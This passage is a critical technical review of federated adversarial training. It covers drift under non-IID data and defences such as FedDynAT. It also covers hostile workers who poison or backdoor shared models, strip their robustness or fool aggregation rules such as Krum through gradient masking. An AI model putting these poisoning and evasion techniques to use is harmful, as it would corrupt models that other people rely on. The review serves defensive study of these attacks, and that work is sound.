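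The federated scores for these two datasets also come from the round with the highest accuracy under attack, so a model that lost its robustness later in training would have received the same score.

### 3,500 users

Zizzo and colleagues then used FE-MNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in 62 classes, divided among about 3,500 users. In each of 2,500 rounds, three users made one pass over their data, so each user took part about twice on average. The perturbation budget was again 0.3, with up to 40 PGD steps.

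Training was unstable and failed to converge when the workers perturbed half or all of their images from the start. It worked when they perturbed only 10% for the first 200 rounds and 80% after that. Waiting until round 400 to raise the share made convergence much slower.

| Training on FE-MNIST | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no perturbed images | 82.61% | 0.0% |
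| Federated, 10% perturbed, then 50% | 74.81% | 27.68% |
| Federated, 10% perturbed, then 80% | 72.28% | 33.69% |
| Central adversarial training | 82.11% | 37.21% |

Under attack, the federated model came within 4 points of the central one, but it lost 10 points on clean images. Central training also had trouble converging and needed the same gradual start, so averaging is not the only cause of the instability.

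The best federated model's 33.69% accuracy under attack is probably an overestimate. With 100 PGD steps and 40 random restarts, accuracy under attack fell by a further 10–20% for all the models trained on FE-MNIST, including the central one. If these are percentage points, the best federated model's accuracy would be 14–24%. The researchers had expected a smaller drop and could not yet explain it.

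They also found the 80% share by trying several values, with a full training run for each. They acknowledge that such a search is not feasible in every federated system, because there may be no one with access to the data it needs.

### When workers hold different classes

Shah and colleagues separated the effect of the data split from that of federated training. They used five workers and one local epoch per round, and perturbed the training images with ten PGD steps, within a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on EMNIST, another dataset of handwritten characters. In the non-IID split of CIFAR-10, each worker had 92% of the images from each of two classes and 2% of the images from each of the other eight. The EMNIST split was more skewed.

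| Training | CIFAR-10, Network-in-Network | CIFAR-10, VGG-9 | EMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, central | 88% / 0% | 91% / 0% | 87% / 0% |
| Ordinary, non-IID | 78.5% / 0% | 86% / 0% | 82.5% / 0% |
| Adversarial, central | 75% / 42% | 75% / 44% | 84.5% / 72% |
| Adversarial, IID | 74.5% / 42% | 75% / 44% | 84% / 72% |
| Adversarial, non-IID | 67% / 36% | 68.5% / 36% | 84% / 58% |

Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under attack. With IID data, federated adversarial training matched central training almost exactly. With non-IID data, accuracy under attack fell by 6 to 14 points.

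Shah and colleagues write that non-IID data reduce both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack much more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Accuracy under attack can't support this comparison, because it was already zero after ordinary training and could not fall. On clean images, only VGG-9 fits the claim. Its non-IID model was 5 points below the central one after ordinary training and 6.5 points below after adversarial training. In the other two comparisons, the gap shrank from 9.5 to 8 points and from 4.5 to 0.5 points.

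Adversarial training also needed more communication. On non-IID CIFAR-10, the Network-in-Network model converged in about 300 rounds with ordinary training and 800 with adversarial training.

### The late drop with many local epochs

Workers can train longer between averagings to save communication rounds. Shah and colleagues found that accuracy under attack then rose much faster and almost reached the level that one local epoch gives after 800 rounds, but it dropped significantly as training continued.

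The scores with five workers and non-IID data show how much robustness this cost:

| Model | One local epoch, at convergence | 20 local epochs, after 50 rounds | 50 local epochs, after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network-in-Network | 67.5% / 36% (800 rounds) | 67.1% / 27.8% | 63.8% / 24.5% |
| VGG-9 | 69% / 35.7% (300 rounds) | 67.7% / 31.3% | 64% / 30.6% |
| EMNIST network | 83.5% / 58% (150 rounds) | 74.1% / 47% | not reported |

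For Network-in-Network with 20 local epochs, clean accuracy was nearly normal, but accuracy under attack was 8 points lower. Tracking only clean accuracy on the server would not have revealed the problem.

Shah and colleagues attribute the drop to drift. Each worker computes perturbations from its own images and its own model, so after many local epochs the perturbations may be effective against that worker's model and few others. Earlier work had found that only perturbations from late in training are effective against the final model. Shah and colleagues therefore argue that drift does little harm early on but matters later, when the perturbations should be making the shared model robust.

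### Why perturbed inputs increase drift

A simple invented example shows how attacks can push workers' models apart. Suppose a single input value separates two classes. It has mean 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both. Worker 1's data are 90% positive and worker 2's are 90% negative. For a worker with a share $\pi$ of its more common class, the best boundary lies at a distance of

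$$b = \frac{\sigma^2}{2(\mu-\epsilon)}\,\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

from the midpoint, on the side of the rarer class. Here $\mu$ is the positive mean, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $\epsilon$ the budget of the attack in training.

Without an attack, $b$ is 0.27, so the two workers' boundaries are 0.55 apart. A budget of 0.5 halves the distance between the classes, and the boundaries end up 1.10 apart. The class is harder to infer from a perturbed input, so each worker relies more on how common the classes are in its own data. Worker 1 misclassifies about 7% of clean inputs from its rare class after ordinary training, and 54% of attacked inputs from that class after adversarial training.

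In this symmetric case, averaging two logistic regressions cancels the difference and puts the boundary back at zero. Averaging deep networks is not guaranteed to do the same, because the workers also change the earlier layers.

Aldahdooh and colleagues describe a further effect, in which a worker runs PGD against a boundary that its own data have already biased, and training on the resulting images can strengthen the bias. This feedback can't occur in the one-dimensional example, because every worker's attack points the same way.

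### Measuring drift with SVCCA

To measure drift, Shah and colleagues used singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which compares the same layer in two networks. Both networks process the same images, and each neuron gives one list of activations. SVCCA first discards combinations of neurons whose activations hardly vary. It then looks for the combination in each network that correlates best with a combination in the other. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the remaining activations, the first correlation is

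$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,b}\ \operatorname{corr}(Xa,\,Yb).$$

The method finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the score is the mean of all the correlations. A score of 1 means the layers contain the same information up to a linear transformation, and a lower score means more drift.

The researchers compared two of the five workers' Network-in-Network models. The first four layers had drifted relatively little. In layers 5 to 8, the models were much more alike with 20 local epochs than with 50. With 50 epochs, they were generally less alike after adversarial training than after ordinary training, especially near the output. These results are consistent with drift reducing robustness, but they show only that the two occur together.

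SVCCA is also unaffected by the order of neurons, which matters in FedAvg because weights are averaged position by position. Two networks with the same neurons in a different order would score 1, yet their average could perform badly. Such reordering is unlikely because the workers start each round from the same weights, but a high score still doesn't guarantee that two models will average well.

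### Reducing local epochs over time

If drift does most of its harm late in training, workers could train for many local epochs at first and fewer later. Shah and colleagues built their remedy, FedDynAT, on this idea. In round $t$, each worker makes about

$$E_t = E_0\,\gamma^{\lfloor t/F\rfloor}$$

passes over its data, rounded to a whole number. With $E_0 = 50$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $F = 5$, the workers start with 50 passes and halve the number every five rounds.

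FedDynAT also uses FedCurv, an existing method that penalizes a worker for moving its weights away from the other workers' last weights. The penalty is larger for weights that matter more to the others' predictions. Without the schedule, FedCurv raised the Network-in-Network model's accuracy under attack from 24.5% to 32% with five workers and 50 local epochs. It made almost no difference for VGG-9 with ten workers.

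With five workers, FedDynAT reached nearly the same scores as one local epoch per round, in far fewer rounds:

| Model | One local epoch | FedDynAT |
|---|---|---|
| Network-in-Network | 67.5% / 36%, 800 rounds | 66.8% / 35.9%, 100 rounds |
| VGG-9 | 69% / 35.7%, 300 rounds | 69.1% / 35.6%, 50 rounds |
| EMNIST network | 83.5% / 58%, 150 rounds | 83.5% / 58%, 50 rounds |

The method saves communication but does not restore the robustness lost to non-IID data. On EMNIST, accuracy under attack was still 14 points below the result from central training. The method may not save much computation. With the schedule above, a worker makes about 550 to 580 passes over its data in 100 rounds, compared with 800 when it trains for one epoch in each of 800 rounds.

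Most of the benefit seems to come from the schedule. After 50 rounds with five workers, Network-in-Network's accuracy under attack was 34.8% with the schedule and plain averaging, and 35.3% when FedCurv was added.

FedDynAT's lead over methods with a fixed number of local epochs is harder to judge, because Shah and colleagues tried 1, 5 and 20 epochs for those methods and reported the setting with the best clean accuracy. At 50 rounds, the reported plain-averaging model had 27.8% accuracy under attack, 7.5 points below FedDynAT, but another setting may have been more robust. At 100 rounds, the reported model had 35%, and FedDynAT's lead was 0.9 points.

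Five years later, Aldahdooh and colleagues reported a result that does not fit the drift account well. They trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10 with five workers and one local epoch per round. Three methods designed to reduce drift (FedProx, FedGate and SCAFFOLD) made the models less robust. With four classes per worker, a small transformer had 29.62% accuracy under attack with FedAvg and between 20% and 22% with the other three methods.

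One possible reason is that a single local epoch left little drift to correct. The correction methods also converged more slowly or erratically, and training stopped after 50 rounds. The FedProx penalty was tuned in earlier work for ordinary training and may be too strong for adversarial training.

### Other ways to lose robustness

The late drop with many local epochs differs from the rise in error under attack during ordinary training. Ordinary training uses no perturbed images, and the model learns features that an attack can reverse. Adversarial training can also lose robustness in two ways that occur even when training is not split across workers.

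Rice, Wong and Kolter described robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). As adversarial training continues, the model keeps improving on attacked training images but gets worse on attacked test images. Stopping training early avoids much of this decline. Wong, Rice and Kolter described catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020). A model trained on FGSM images can abruptly lose almost all its resistance to PGD while still resisting FGSM.

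| Decline | Training images | What identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Clean | Clean error falls while error under attack rises |
| Drift from many local epochs | Perturbed | More frequent averaging prevents the drop |
| Robust overfitting | Perturbed | Accuracy rises on attacked training images and falls on attacked test images |
| Catastrophic overfitting | Perturbed, usually with FGSM | Accuracy under PGD collapses while accuracy under FGSM stays high |

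Catastrophic overfitting probably doesn't explain the drop that Shah and colleagues found, because their workers trained with ten-step PGD. Robust overfitting is harder to rule out, because a worker that trains on its own 10,000 images 20 times in a row may overfit them before the server averages the models. The total amount of training doesn't explain the difference in robustness, since 20 epochs in each of 50 rounds make 1,000 passes over the data, not many more than the 800 passes of the more robust model.

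Running 20 local epochs on IID data would help distinguish overfitting from drift, because overfitting should persist while drift shrinks. All the IID results in the paper use one local epoch. Accuracy on attacked training images would also help.

### Defences after the first trials

These early experiments used small networks and mostly basic averaging. Researchers have since tried to share more varied examples, correct for missing classes, change how much each worker counts, or reduce the resources training requires.

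In *Ensemble Federated Adversarial Training with Non-IID data*, Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had each worker perturb images from a public dataset and send them to the others, which avoided sharing private data. In five tests on digit datasets, accuracy under transferred 40-step PGD was 5 to 24 points above the baseline. The researchers did not aim to resist attackers who know the model's weights because they considered such attackers unusual, but every worker in federated learning has the weights.

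*CalFAT* (2022) corrects for the mix of classes. During training, it adds the logarithm of each class's share of the worker's data to the model's score for that class. In the example with one input value, this term gives worker 1's common class an advantage of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, which is exactly the bias the model would otherwise learn. Both workers can then learn a boundary at zero, whatever the budget. In a real network, the method corrects for class frequencies but not for differences between images of the same class.

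*Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning* (2023) also starts from the finding that adversarial training increases the differences between workers. In its method, SFAT, the server adjusts each worker's weight in the average according to that worker's loss on perturbed images. DBFAT, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead changes the training at each worker. It weights training images based on the model's decision boundary and adds a penalty that uses the shared model.

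Memory is another limit, because adversarial training works better with large networks, which a phone may not be able to train. *FedProphet* (2024) splits a network into modules that a device can train one at a time, each with a temporary output layer and its own loss. Improving a module's loss may not improve the whole network, so the method tries to keep the modules consistent. Its tests on CIFAR-10 include VGG16, which needs five times as much memory as the small network used for comparison.

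Jia, Chen and Wu (2026), in *SAFE*, instead reduce the computation needed for the attack. They train classifiers of brain signals, treating each person as a worker, and use FGSM, so training takes only about twice as much computation as ordinary training. Workers also perturb the model's weights during training and normalize each batch of signals separately. In tests on five datasets with 8 to 14 people each, SAFE had better clean accuracy and robustness than 14 other methods, including centrally trained ones. This doesn't show that averaging makes models more robust, because batch normalization also corrects for differences between people and could be used in central training too. FGSM training can cause catastrophic overfitting, but the researchers also tested with PGD and AutoAttack, a set of stronger attacks, which should reveal it.

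Aldahdooh and colleagues proposed a new way to weight the workers, FedWAvg. The server computes the cosine similarity $c_k$ between the last layer of worker $k$ and that of the shared model, and gives the worker the weight

$$\frac{e^{q c_k}}{\sum_j e^{q c_j}}.$$

With similarities of 0.95 and 0.85, the first worker counts 1.1 times as much as the second when $q = 1$ and 2.7 times as much when $q = 10$. The paper proves that the weighted average of the workers' directional drift in this layer is never higher than with equal weights, but includes the caveat that this does not guarantee a more robust model. In its experiments, the weights became nearly equal after about ten rounds, so the method mainly affects the early rounds.

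In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) made the workers' data more alike by sharing some of it. They tried shares from 0% to 100% and highlighted the result at 40%.

### Scores from 2022 to 2026

These are some of the resulting scores on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Data | Attack | Clean / under attack |
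|---|---|---|---|
| CalFAT | Uneven classes | Five attacks | 64.69% / 22.91–35.03% |
| Dang and colleagues | IID | FGSM | 66.23% / 51.51% |
| Dang and colleagues | Two classes per worker | FGSM | 26.67% / 24.54% |
| Dang and colleagues, 40% shared | Two classes per worker | FGSM | 70.09% / 54.79% |
| Aldahdooh and colleagues, FedAvg | IID | PGD, 7 steps, 8/255 | 82.73% / 35.57% |
| Aldahdooh and colleagues, FedAvg | Four classes per worker | PGD, 7 steps, 8/255 | 75.18% / 29.62% |
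| Aldahdooh and colleagues, FedAvg | Two classes per worker | PGD, 7 steps, 8/255 | 58.51% / 10.83% |
| Aldahdooh and colleagues, FedWAvg, $q=10$ | Two classes per worker | PGD, 7 steps, 8/255 | 58.20% / 14.01% |

Aldahdooh and colleagues' scores are for one small transformer. With two classes per worker, it had almost no robustness left. It scored 10.83%, and a model that gave every image the same label would score 10% under any attack. FedWAvg's 14.01% is only a little better. For a larger transformer, FedWAvg raised the score from 4.96% to 13.79% but lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points. With four classes per worker, FedWAvg brought no consistent improvement.

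Dang and colleagues report much higher numbers, but against FGSM, which is a weaker attack than PGD. They also add small random noise to the test images to disrupt the perturbations. An attacker who expects the noise can average the gradient over many noisy copies of an image, so testing with an attack that doesn't account for the noise may overstate robustness.

The same caution applies to their comparison with *CalFAT*. Their method reached 50.17% under attack, which they describe as a 43.3% improvement. That percentage is relative and matches a baseline of 35.03%, the highest of CalFAT's five scores. Their model also had the benefit of shared data, and sharing at 40% removes much of the reason for using federated learning.

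Comparisons with the 2021 results are unreliable too. Aldahdooh and colleagues started from models pretrained on ImageNet and enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels. If the attack ran on the enlarged images, it could change 49 times as many values as an attack on the originals, each by the same maximum of 8/255. The scores therefore don't show whether robustness has improved over the years. In both sets of results, scores are lower when the classes are split unevenly among workers, whether the model is a small convolutional network or a transformer.

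### A language model

A word can't be changed by a small amount, so text needs a different kind of perturbation. In *SafeLM*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) perturb the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model across 10 to 100 workers, which trained small added matrices (a method called LoRA) and used PGD to perturb the embeddings. The description of the experiments doesn't give the perturbation budget.

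| Method | AdvGLUE: clean / adversarial | ANLI: clean / adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 87.3% / 63.7% | 62.1% / 41.3% |
| FedAvg with adversarial training | 85.1% / 74.2% | 61.8% / 52.4% |
| SafeLM | 86.9% / 77.3% | 62.4% / 55.1% |

Adversarial training alone raised adversarial accuracy by about 11 points on both benchmarks and lowered clean accuracy by at most about 2 points. That is a much better tradeoff than on images, but the tests are not equivalent because AdvGLUE and ANLI are fixed collections of difficult texts that people prepared in advance. The scores therefore don't measure how well the model would resist a new attack computed from its own gradients.

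There are also reasons to doubt the results. Mohammad and Bayazıt label some of their training curves "simulated", and their benchmark for harmful content, CIC-IDS2017, is a dataset of network traffic. Their compression formula turns each value in a worker's update into +1 if it is at least as large as the median absolute value, and into −1 otherwise. If the values are spread evenly around zero, about three quarters become −1, including half of the positive ones. The server would then push most weights in the same direction in every round, which is hard to reconcile with the high accuracies in the table.

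## Hostile workers in the laboratory and in deployed systems

All the workers in the trials of adversarial training were honest. A few hostile workers can remove the robustness the others build up, and the usual tests may miss the loss. In one experiment on MNIST, the shared model had 82% accuracy under a standard PGD attack but only 0.3% under a better attack. Servers can replace the plain average with rules that limit each worker's influence, but most federated-learning software offers no such rule, and the rules become unreliable as the share of hostile workers grows. An attacker would find it hard to control a large share of millions of phones, but a single hostile member of a five-hospital consortium is already a fifth of the workers.

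### Three replacements for the average

The simplest replacement is the trimmed mean. For each weight in the network, the server sorts the $n$ values it received, drops the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest, and averages the rest:

$$\mathrm{TM}^{(f)}(z_1,\dots,z_n)=\frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{j=f+1}^{n-f} z_{(j)}.$$

Here $z_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th smallest value and $f$ is the number of hostile workers that the server wants to withstand.

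Suppose five workers send 0.10, 0.12, 0.16, 0.24 and 7.3 for one weight, and the last is hostile. The plain average is 1.58. With $f=1$, the server drops 0.10 and 7.3 and gets $(0.12+0.16+0.24)/3\approx 0.173$, close to the honest workers' average of 0.155.

The hostile worker still has some influence. If it sends −10, the server drops −10 and 0.24, and the result is 0.127. The worker can therefore move the weight only between 0.127 and 0.173. A shift within this range is harmless for one weight, but a network may have millions, and small shifts in all of them can add up.

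Krum keeps only one worker's update. The server measures the distance between every two updates, over all the weights at once, and scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours. The update with the lowest score becomes the result. For the same five values, treated as updates with a single weight, each score uses two neighbours:

| Update | Two nearest updates | Score |
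|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.12 and 0.16 | 0.0040 |
| 0.12 | 0.10 and 0.16 | 0.0020 |
| 0.16 | 0.12 and 0.10 | 0.0052 |
| 0.24 | 0.16 and 0.12 | 0.0208 |
| 7.3 | 0.24 and 0.16 | 100.8 |

Krum picks 0.12. In a large network, though, the sum over all weights can hide a big change in one of them. If two honest updates differ by 0.001 in each of a million weights, their squared distance is 1. An update that differs from an honest one by 1 in a single weight, and matches it in all the others, has the same squared distance from it.

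Bulyan combines Krum with a trimmed mean. The server applies Krum repeatedly until it has $n-2f$ updates, then computes a trimmed mean of these for each weight, which removes isolated outliers. Bulyan tolerates fewer hostile workers than either rule alone. With 51 workers, it is designed to withstand 12 hostile ones, while the other two rules can each withstand 24.

All three rules also discard some of what honest workers send. With 51 workers and $f=24$, the trimmed mean uses only 3 of the 51 values for each weight.

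### Adversarial training with 24 hostile workers

*FAT* tested the three rules during adversarial training with 51 workers, using the largest number of hostile workers each rule should withstand. Its trimmed mean differs slightly from the one above because it keeps the $n-2f$ values closest to the median.

The hostile workers tried to stop the model from converging under the trimmed mean and Bulyan, using updates close enough to the honest ones for the server to accept. Under Krum, they tried to make the model look robust when it was not. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

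| Dataset and rule | No hostile workers | Hostile workers |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain average | 99.09% / 90.92% | not tested |
| MNIST, trimmed mean | 99.03% / 92.82% | 93.98% / 46.20% |
| MNIST, Bulyan | 99.06% / 92.71% | 96.57% / 79.01% |
| MNIST, Krum | 97.41% / 81.82% | 88.42% / 81.99% by PGD, 0.29% by a better attack |
| Fashion-MNIST, plain average | 88.67% / 69.41% | not tested |
| Fashion-MNIST, trimmed mean | 85.07% / 69.07% | 70.02% / 50.54% |
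| Fashion-MNIST, Bulyan | 88.94% / 69.97% | 78.09% / 60.09% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Krum | 85.49% / 70.02% | 77.33% / 67.41% by PGD, 4.19% by a better attack |

On MNIST with the trimmed mean, hostile workers lowered clean accuracy by 5 points and accuracy under attack by 47 points, to 46.20%. Even that figure overstates the model's robustness, because it comes from the best round and accuracy under attack fell quickly afterwards.

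Zizzo and colleagues conclude that only Bulyan offered meaningful protection. But Bulyan faced 12 hostile workers and the trimmed mean faced 24, so the comparison doesn't show which rule is better against the same number of hostile workers. A trimmed mean set to tolerate 12 would have averaged 27 values per weight instead of 3 and might have done much better.

The Krum result is the most worrying because a server that checked the model only with PGD would have found nothing wrong. The hostile workers had caused gradient masking, where the model's gradients no longer guide an attack even though damaging perturbations still exist. This can happen when the gradients are so small that the computer rounds them to zero.

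The better attack rescales the model's output scores before it computes gradients. Perturbations made on a different model also exposed the problem, with accuracies of 12.64% on MNIST and 33.74% on Fashion-MNIST. The Fashion-MNIST accuracy is still far above 4.19%, so a transferred attack alone would have overstated the model's robustness. The deception didn't work against the trimmed mean or Bulyan because it requires fine control over the weights, which averaging around the median removes.

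Clean accuracy, or accuracy under one standard attack, can therefore hide a large loss of robustness. Clean accuracy did give some warning in these tests, falling by 9 points under Krum on MNIST and 15 points under the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST. But the researchers could compare each run with one that had no hostile workers, and the operator of a real system usually can't.

### Workers who remove robustness on purpose

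Clean accuracy can even rise while hostile workers destroy robustness. Kim, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, studied attackers who want a model that works well on normal inputs but fails on perturbed ones. The study used 40 workers and adversarial training.

In the first test, a single hostile worker replaced the shared model with an ordinary, non-robust one. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD fell from 42.7% to 0.4%, while clean accuracy rose from 80.5% to 85.0%. Clean accuracy also rose on two of the three other datasets. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy and the attack reverses that loss, so an operator who monitors only clean accuracy might mistake the attack for an improvement.

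This worker already had a non-robust model to send, an assumption that Kim and colleagues call unreasonable. They show that a few cooperating workers can derive a non-robust model from the robust shared model within ten rounds.

A trimmed mean stopped the attack when one worker tried it in a single round, and accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 stayed at 42.3%. It did not stop the attack when several workers attacked repeatedly. The table gives accuracy under PGD after 20 rounds of attack, during which clean accuracy stayed between 78% and 83%. The hybrid rule uses the median for five of the network's 21 layers and the trimmed mean for the rest. The five layers were chosen mainly because robust and ordinary models differ most there.

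| Hostile workers out of 40 | Values dropped at each end | Trimmed mean | Hybrid rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.1% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 12.0% | 22.5% |
| 10 | 4 | 1.0% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 8 | 12.1% | 23.7% |

In every row, there are more hostile workers than values dropped at each end, so some hostile values can survive even if they all lie on the same side. The trimmed mean's guarantee doesn't cover that case. These results show what happens when a server underestimates the number of attackers, which is a realistic mistake, but they don't show that a correctly set trimmed mean fails. *FAT* tested a trimmed mean set to match the number of hostile workers, and accuracy under attack on MNIST still fell by half.

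Taking the median of each weight worked better. It kept most of the robustness unless more than half of the workers were hostile. However, even without an attack, it did poorly when only 15 of the 40 workers had enough computing power to produce perturbed training images. Robustness was 20% lower than when all workers produced the same share of perturbed images, and 14% lower with the trimmed mean. The median probably did poorly because it follows the majority, and most workers were training on clean images.

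Kim and colleagues prefer the trimmed mean for privacy because they class it as linear in the workers' updates. Linear rules are compatible with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. But the trimmed mean isn't linear. Computing it requires sorting the individual values before dropping any, so it has much the same privacy problem as the median.

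### What a worker can achieve by changing only its data

The hostile workers in these tests sent arbitrary updates. A worker that runs the official training software may be able to change only its data. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* left open how far such a worker can reproduce the effects of arbitrary updates.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, answered the question for personalized federated learning, in which each worker $k$ keeps its own model $\theta_k$ and the server keeps a shared model $\rho$. Training minimizes

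$$\sum_k \mathcal{L}_k(\theta_k, D_k)+\lambda\sum_k\|\rho-\theta_k\|^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_k$ is the loss on worker $k$'s data $D_k$ and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the models pull on one another. The theorem requires convex losses, and also that a worker with enough consistent data ends up with the model that those data describe. Then, if a worker can steer the shared model to some target with arbitrary updates that settle down over time, it can get as close to the target as it likes with altered data alone.

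At the minimum, $\rho$ is the average of the workers' models. If ten honest models stay at 0, a hostile worker's own model has to be at 11 to move the average to 1. The worker doesn't need to forge an update, because normal training on enough data that fit a model at 11 will produce that model.

In an experiment on MNIST, one hostile worker with 2,000 data points made the shared model label each digit as the next one up, even though ten honest workers held 60,000 data points in total. But the model was a linear classifier, and the hostile images had pixel values outside the normal range. A version with valid pixels worked equally well but needed far more data. The attack with arbitrary updates failed when the researchers replaced the squared distance in the formula with the plain distance, which limits each worker's influence on the shared model.

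Deep networks don't generally meet the theorem's conditions, since different weights can compute the same function. Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest that the result essentially still holds if the workers train only the last layer.

The theorem also lets the hostile worker choose any inputs and any labels. The proof does not cover the perturbed-training attack, in which the worker keeps the correct labels, moves each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, and so may not be able to describe a model at 11.

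Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, go further and call attacks with correct labels unfeasible when the workers' data are non-IID. That claim is too strong, because in the radio experiments three out of ten workers attacking this way lowered accuracy by 17 to 34 points on non-IID data, though they used very large perturbations.

### Why no aggregation rule can be perfect

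A server can't always tell a hostile worker from an honest one with unusual data. Suppose each of ten workers reports gradients that pull a single weight towards its own data, eight towards 0 and two towards 4. If the two are hostile, the best value for the honest workers is 0. If instead the two are honest and two of the other eight are hostile, the honest workers are six at 0 and two at 4, and the best value is 1. The server receives the same gradients in both cases. If it chooses 0.5, it is off by 0.5 either way, and any other choice is off by more in one of the cases.

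Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, turn this argument into a lower bound. With $f$ hostile workers out of $n$ who change only their data, any algorithm can end up with a loss above the minimum by an amount of order

$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu},$$

where $\zeta^2$ limits how much the honest workers' gradients differ and $\mu$ measures how steep the loss is away from its minimum. They also prove that a trimmed mean, combined with momentum at the workers, keeps the excess loss to the same order even when hostile workers send arbitrary updates. In this sense, a defence against arbitrary updates is not excessive for a server that worries only about bad data.

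"The same order" leaves room for a large constant, however. Putting 51 workers into the paper's explicit bounds gives these values, in units of $\zeta^2/\mu$, once training has run long enough for the other terms to vanish:

| Hostile workers out of 51 | Lower bound, any rule, altered data only | Upper bound, trimmed mean, arbitrary updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 3.7 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 17 |
| 24 | 0.22 | 1,944 |

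With 24 hostile workers, the bounds differ by a factor of almost 9,000, so arbitrary updates could be far more harmful than altered data without contradicting the theorem. The paper's matching result assumes that the hostile share stays a fixed distance below one half, and 24 out of 51 is close to one half.

If all honest workers have the same data, $\zeta$ is zero and the permanent error disappears, although hostile workers can still slow training. The error also depends on how an attacker distributes the corrupted examples. If every worker has a few, the error doesn't depend on how much the workers' data differ, but if the same number is concentrated in a few fully hostile workers, the error grows with those differences. Hostile workers are therefore more damaging than scattered bad examples in networks with very uneven data.

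The theorem concerns attackers who want to raise the average loss. It doesn't cover an attack like the one Kim and colleagues studied, which keeps the loss on clean inputs low and removes only the robustness.

### How many phones could an attacker control?

Twenty-four hostile workers out of 51 is a useful stress test, but an attacker would struggle to control that large a share of a phone network. Xiong and colleagues note that papers on poisoning often assume an attacker controls up to 10% to 25% of the workers. They say that for a keyboard app with billions of users, this could mean controlling more than 10 million people's devices. This understates the number, since 10% of one billion is 100 million.

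*Back to the Drawing Board*, a 2022 review by Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, re-examined existing attacks under conditions closer to production systems. According to Xiong and colleagues, it found that most are less effective at scale than claimed, even when the server has no special defence.

Farhadkhani and colleagues dispute the related claim that arbitrary updates are an unrealistic threat, because they prove that a worker can get the same result with data. Their proof addresses what a hostile worker can send, but not how many hostile workers there are. On that question, they note that fake accounts are cheap and that Facebook reported removing around 6 billion in 2019. But training takes place on phones, so the comparison with social-media accounts holds only where the operator lets anyone join without checking the device.

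*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test, which is a simulation despite the paper's title. Between 1% and 10% of the 100 workers are hostile. The server picks ten workers at random each round and uses plain FedAvg. In the "practical" setting, the workers also have uneven data, different computing speeds and unreliable connections.

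The published results cover six backdoor attacks, which teach the model to misclassify inputs that contain a trigger chosen by the attacker. Under idealized conditions, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the six datasets. Under practical conditions, one attack stayed effective on a table of hospital records while three others were much weaker, and several attacks still worked well on photographs and text. Adding hostile workers did not always make an attack stronger. One attack reached a high success rate but also ruined the model's accuracy on clean inputs, which would expose the attack.

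Random selection explains part of the difference. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker needs about 70 of the 100 workers to have a 99% chance of getting at least four among the ten selected in a given round. They also put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds in a row at 0.001%, but that figure is for one particular worker with a one-in-ten chance of selection each round. If ten of the 100 workers are hostile, the chance that each of five rounds includes at least one of them is about 13%.

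A hostile share of 1% to 10% may also be too high for phones. One percent is one worker in a simulation of 100, but 10 million in a network of a billion. On the other hand, Chen and colleagues don't let hostile workers enlarge their updates, reasoning that this harms clean accuracy and attracts attention. But in the test by Kim and colleagues, one oversized update among 40 workers removed the model's robustness, and clean accuracy went up. A small hostile share is reassuring only if the server also limits the size of each update.

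Many servers may have no such protection. Chen and colleagues list 14 federated-learning platforms, nine of them from industry. Only three of the 14 have a built-in robust aggregation rule: IBM's, Alibaba's and the academic platform Flower. Companies may add their own defences to the software. Four of the nine industrial platforms support secure aggregation, which in its basic form prevents the server from computing Krum's distances or sorting values for a trimmed mean.

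None of these experiments involved an attack on a live system, so they don't show how often hostile workers have tried to manipulate a deployed federated model, or whether anyone has used FGSM or PGD perturbations to do it. A lack of public reports would be weak evidence of safety, because an operator who sees only the sum of the updates has little chance of spotting one bad worker.

### When the workers are hospitals or banks

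The argument about numbers works only for large networks. In a consortium of eight organisations, one hostile member makes up the same share of the workers as the five out of 40 that defeated the trimmed mean in the tests by Kim and colleagues. In a consortium of ten, one hostile member makes up the same share as the single attacker that lowered the radio classifier's accuracy by 11 points. Small consortia can also include every member in every round, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for the server to pick it. Chen and colleagues studied only phone-type networks, so their reassuring results don't apply to small consortia.

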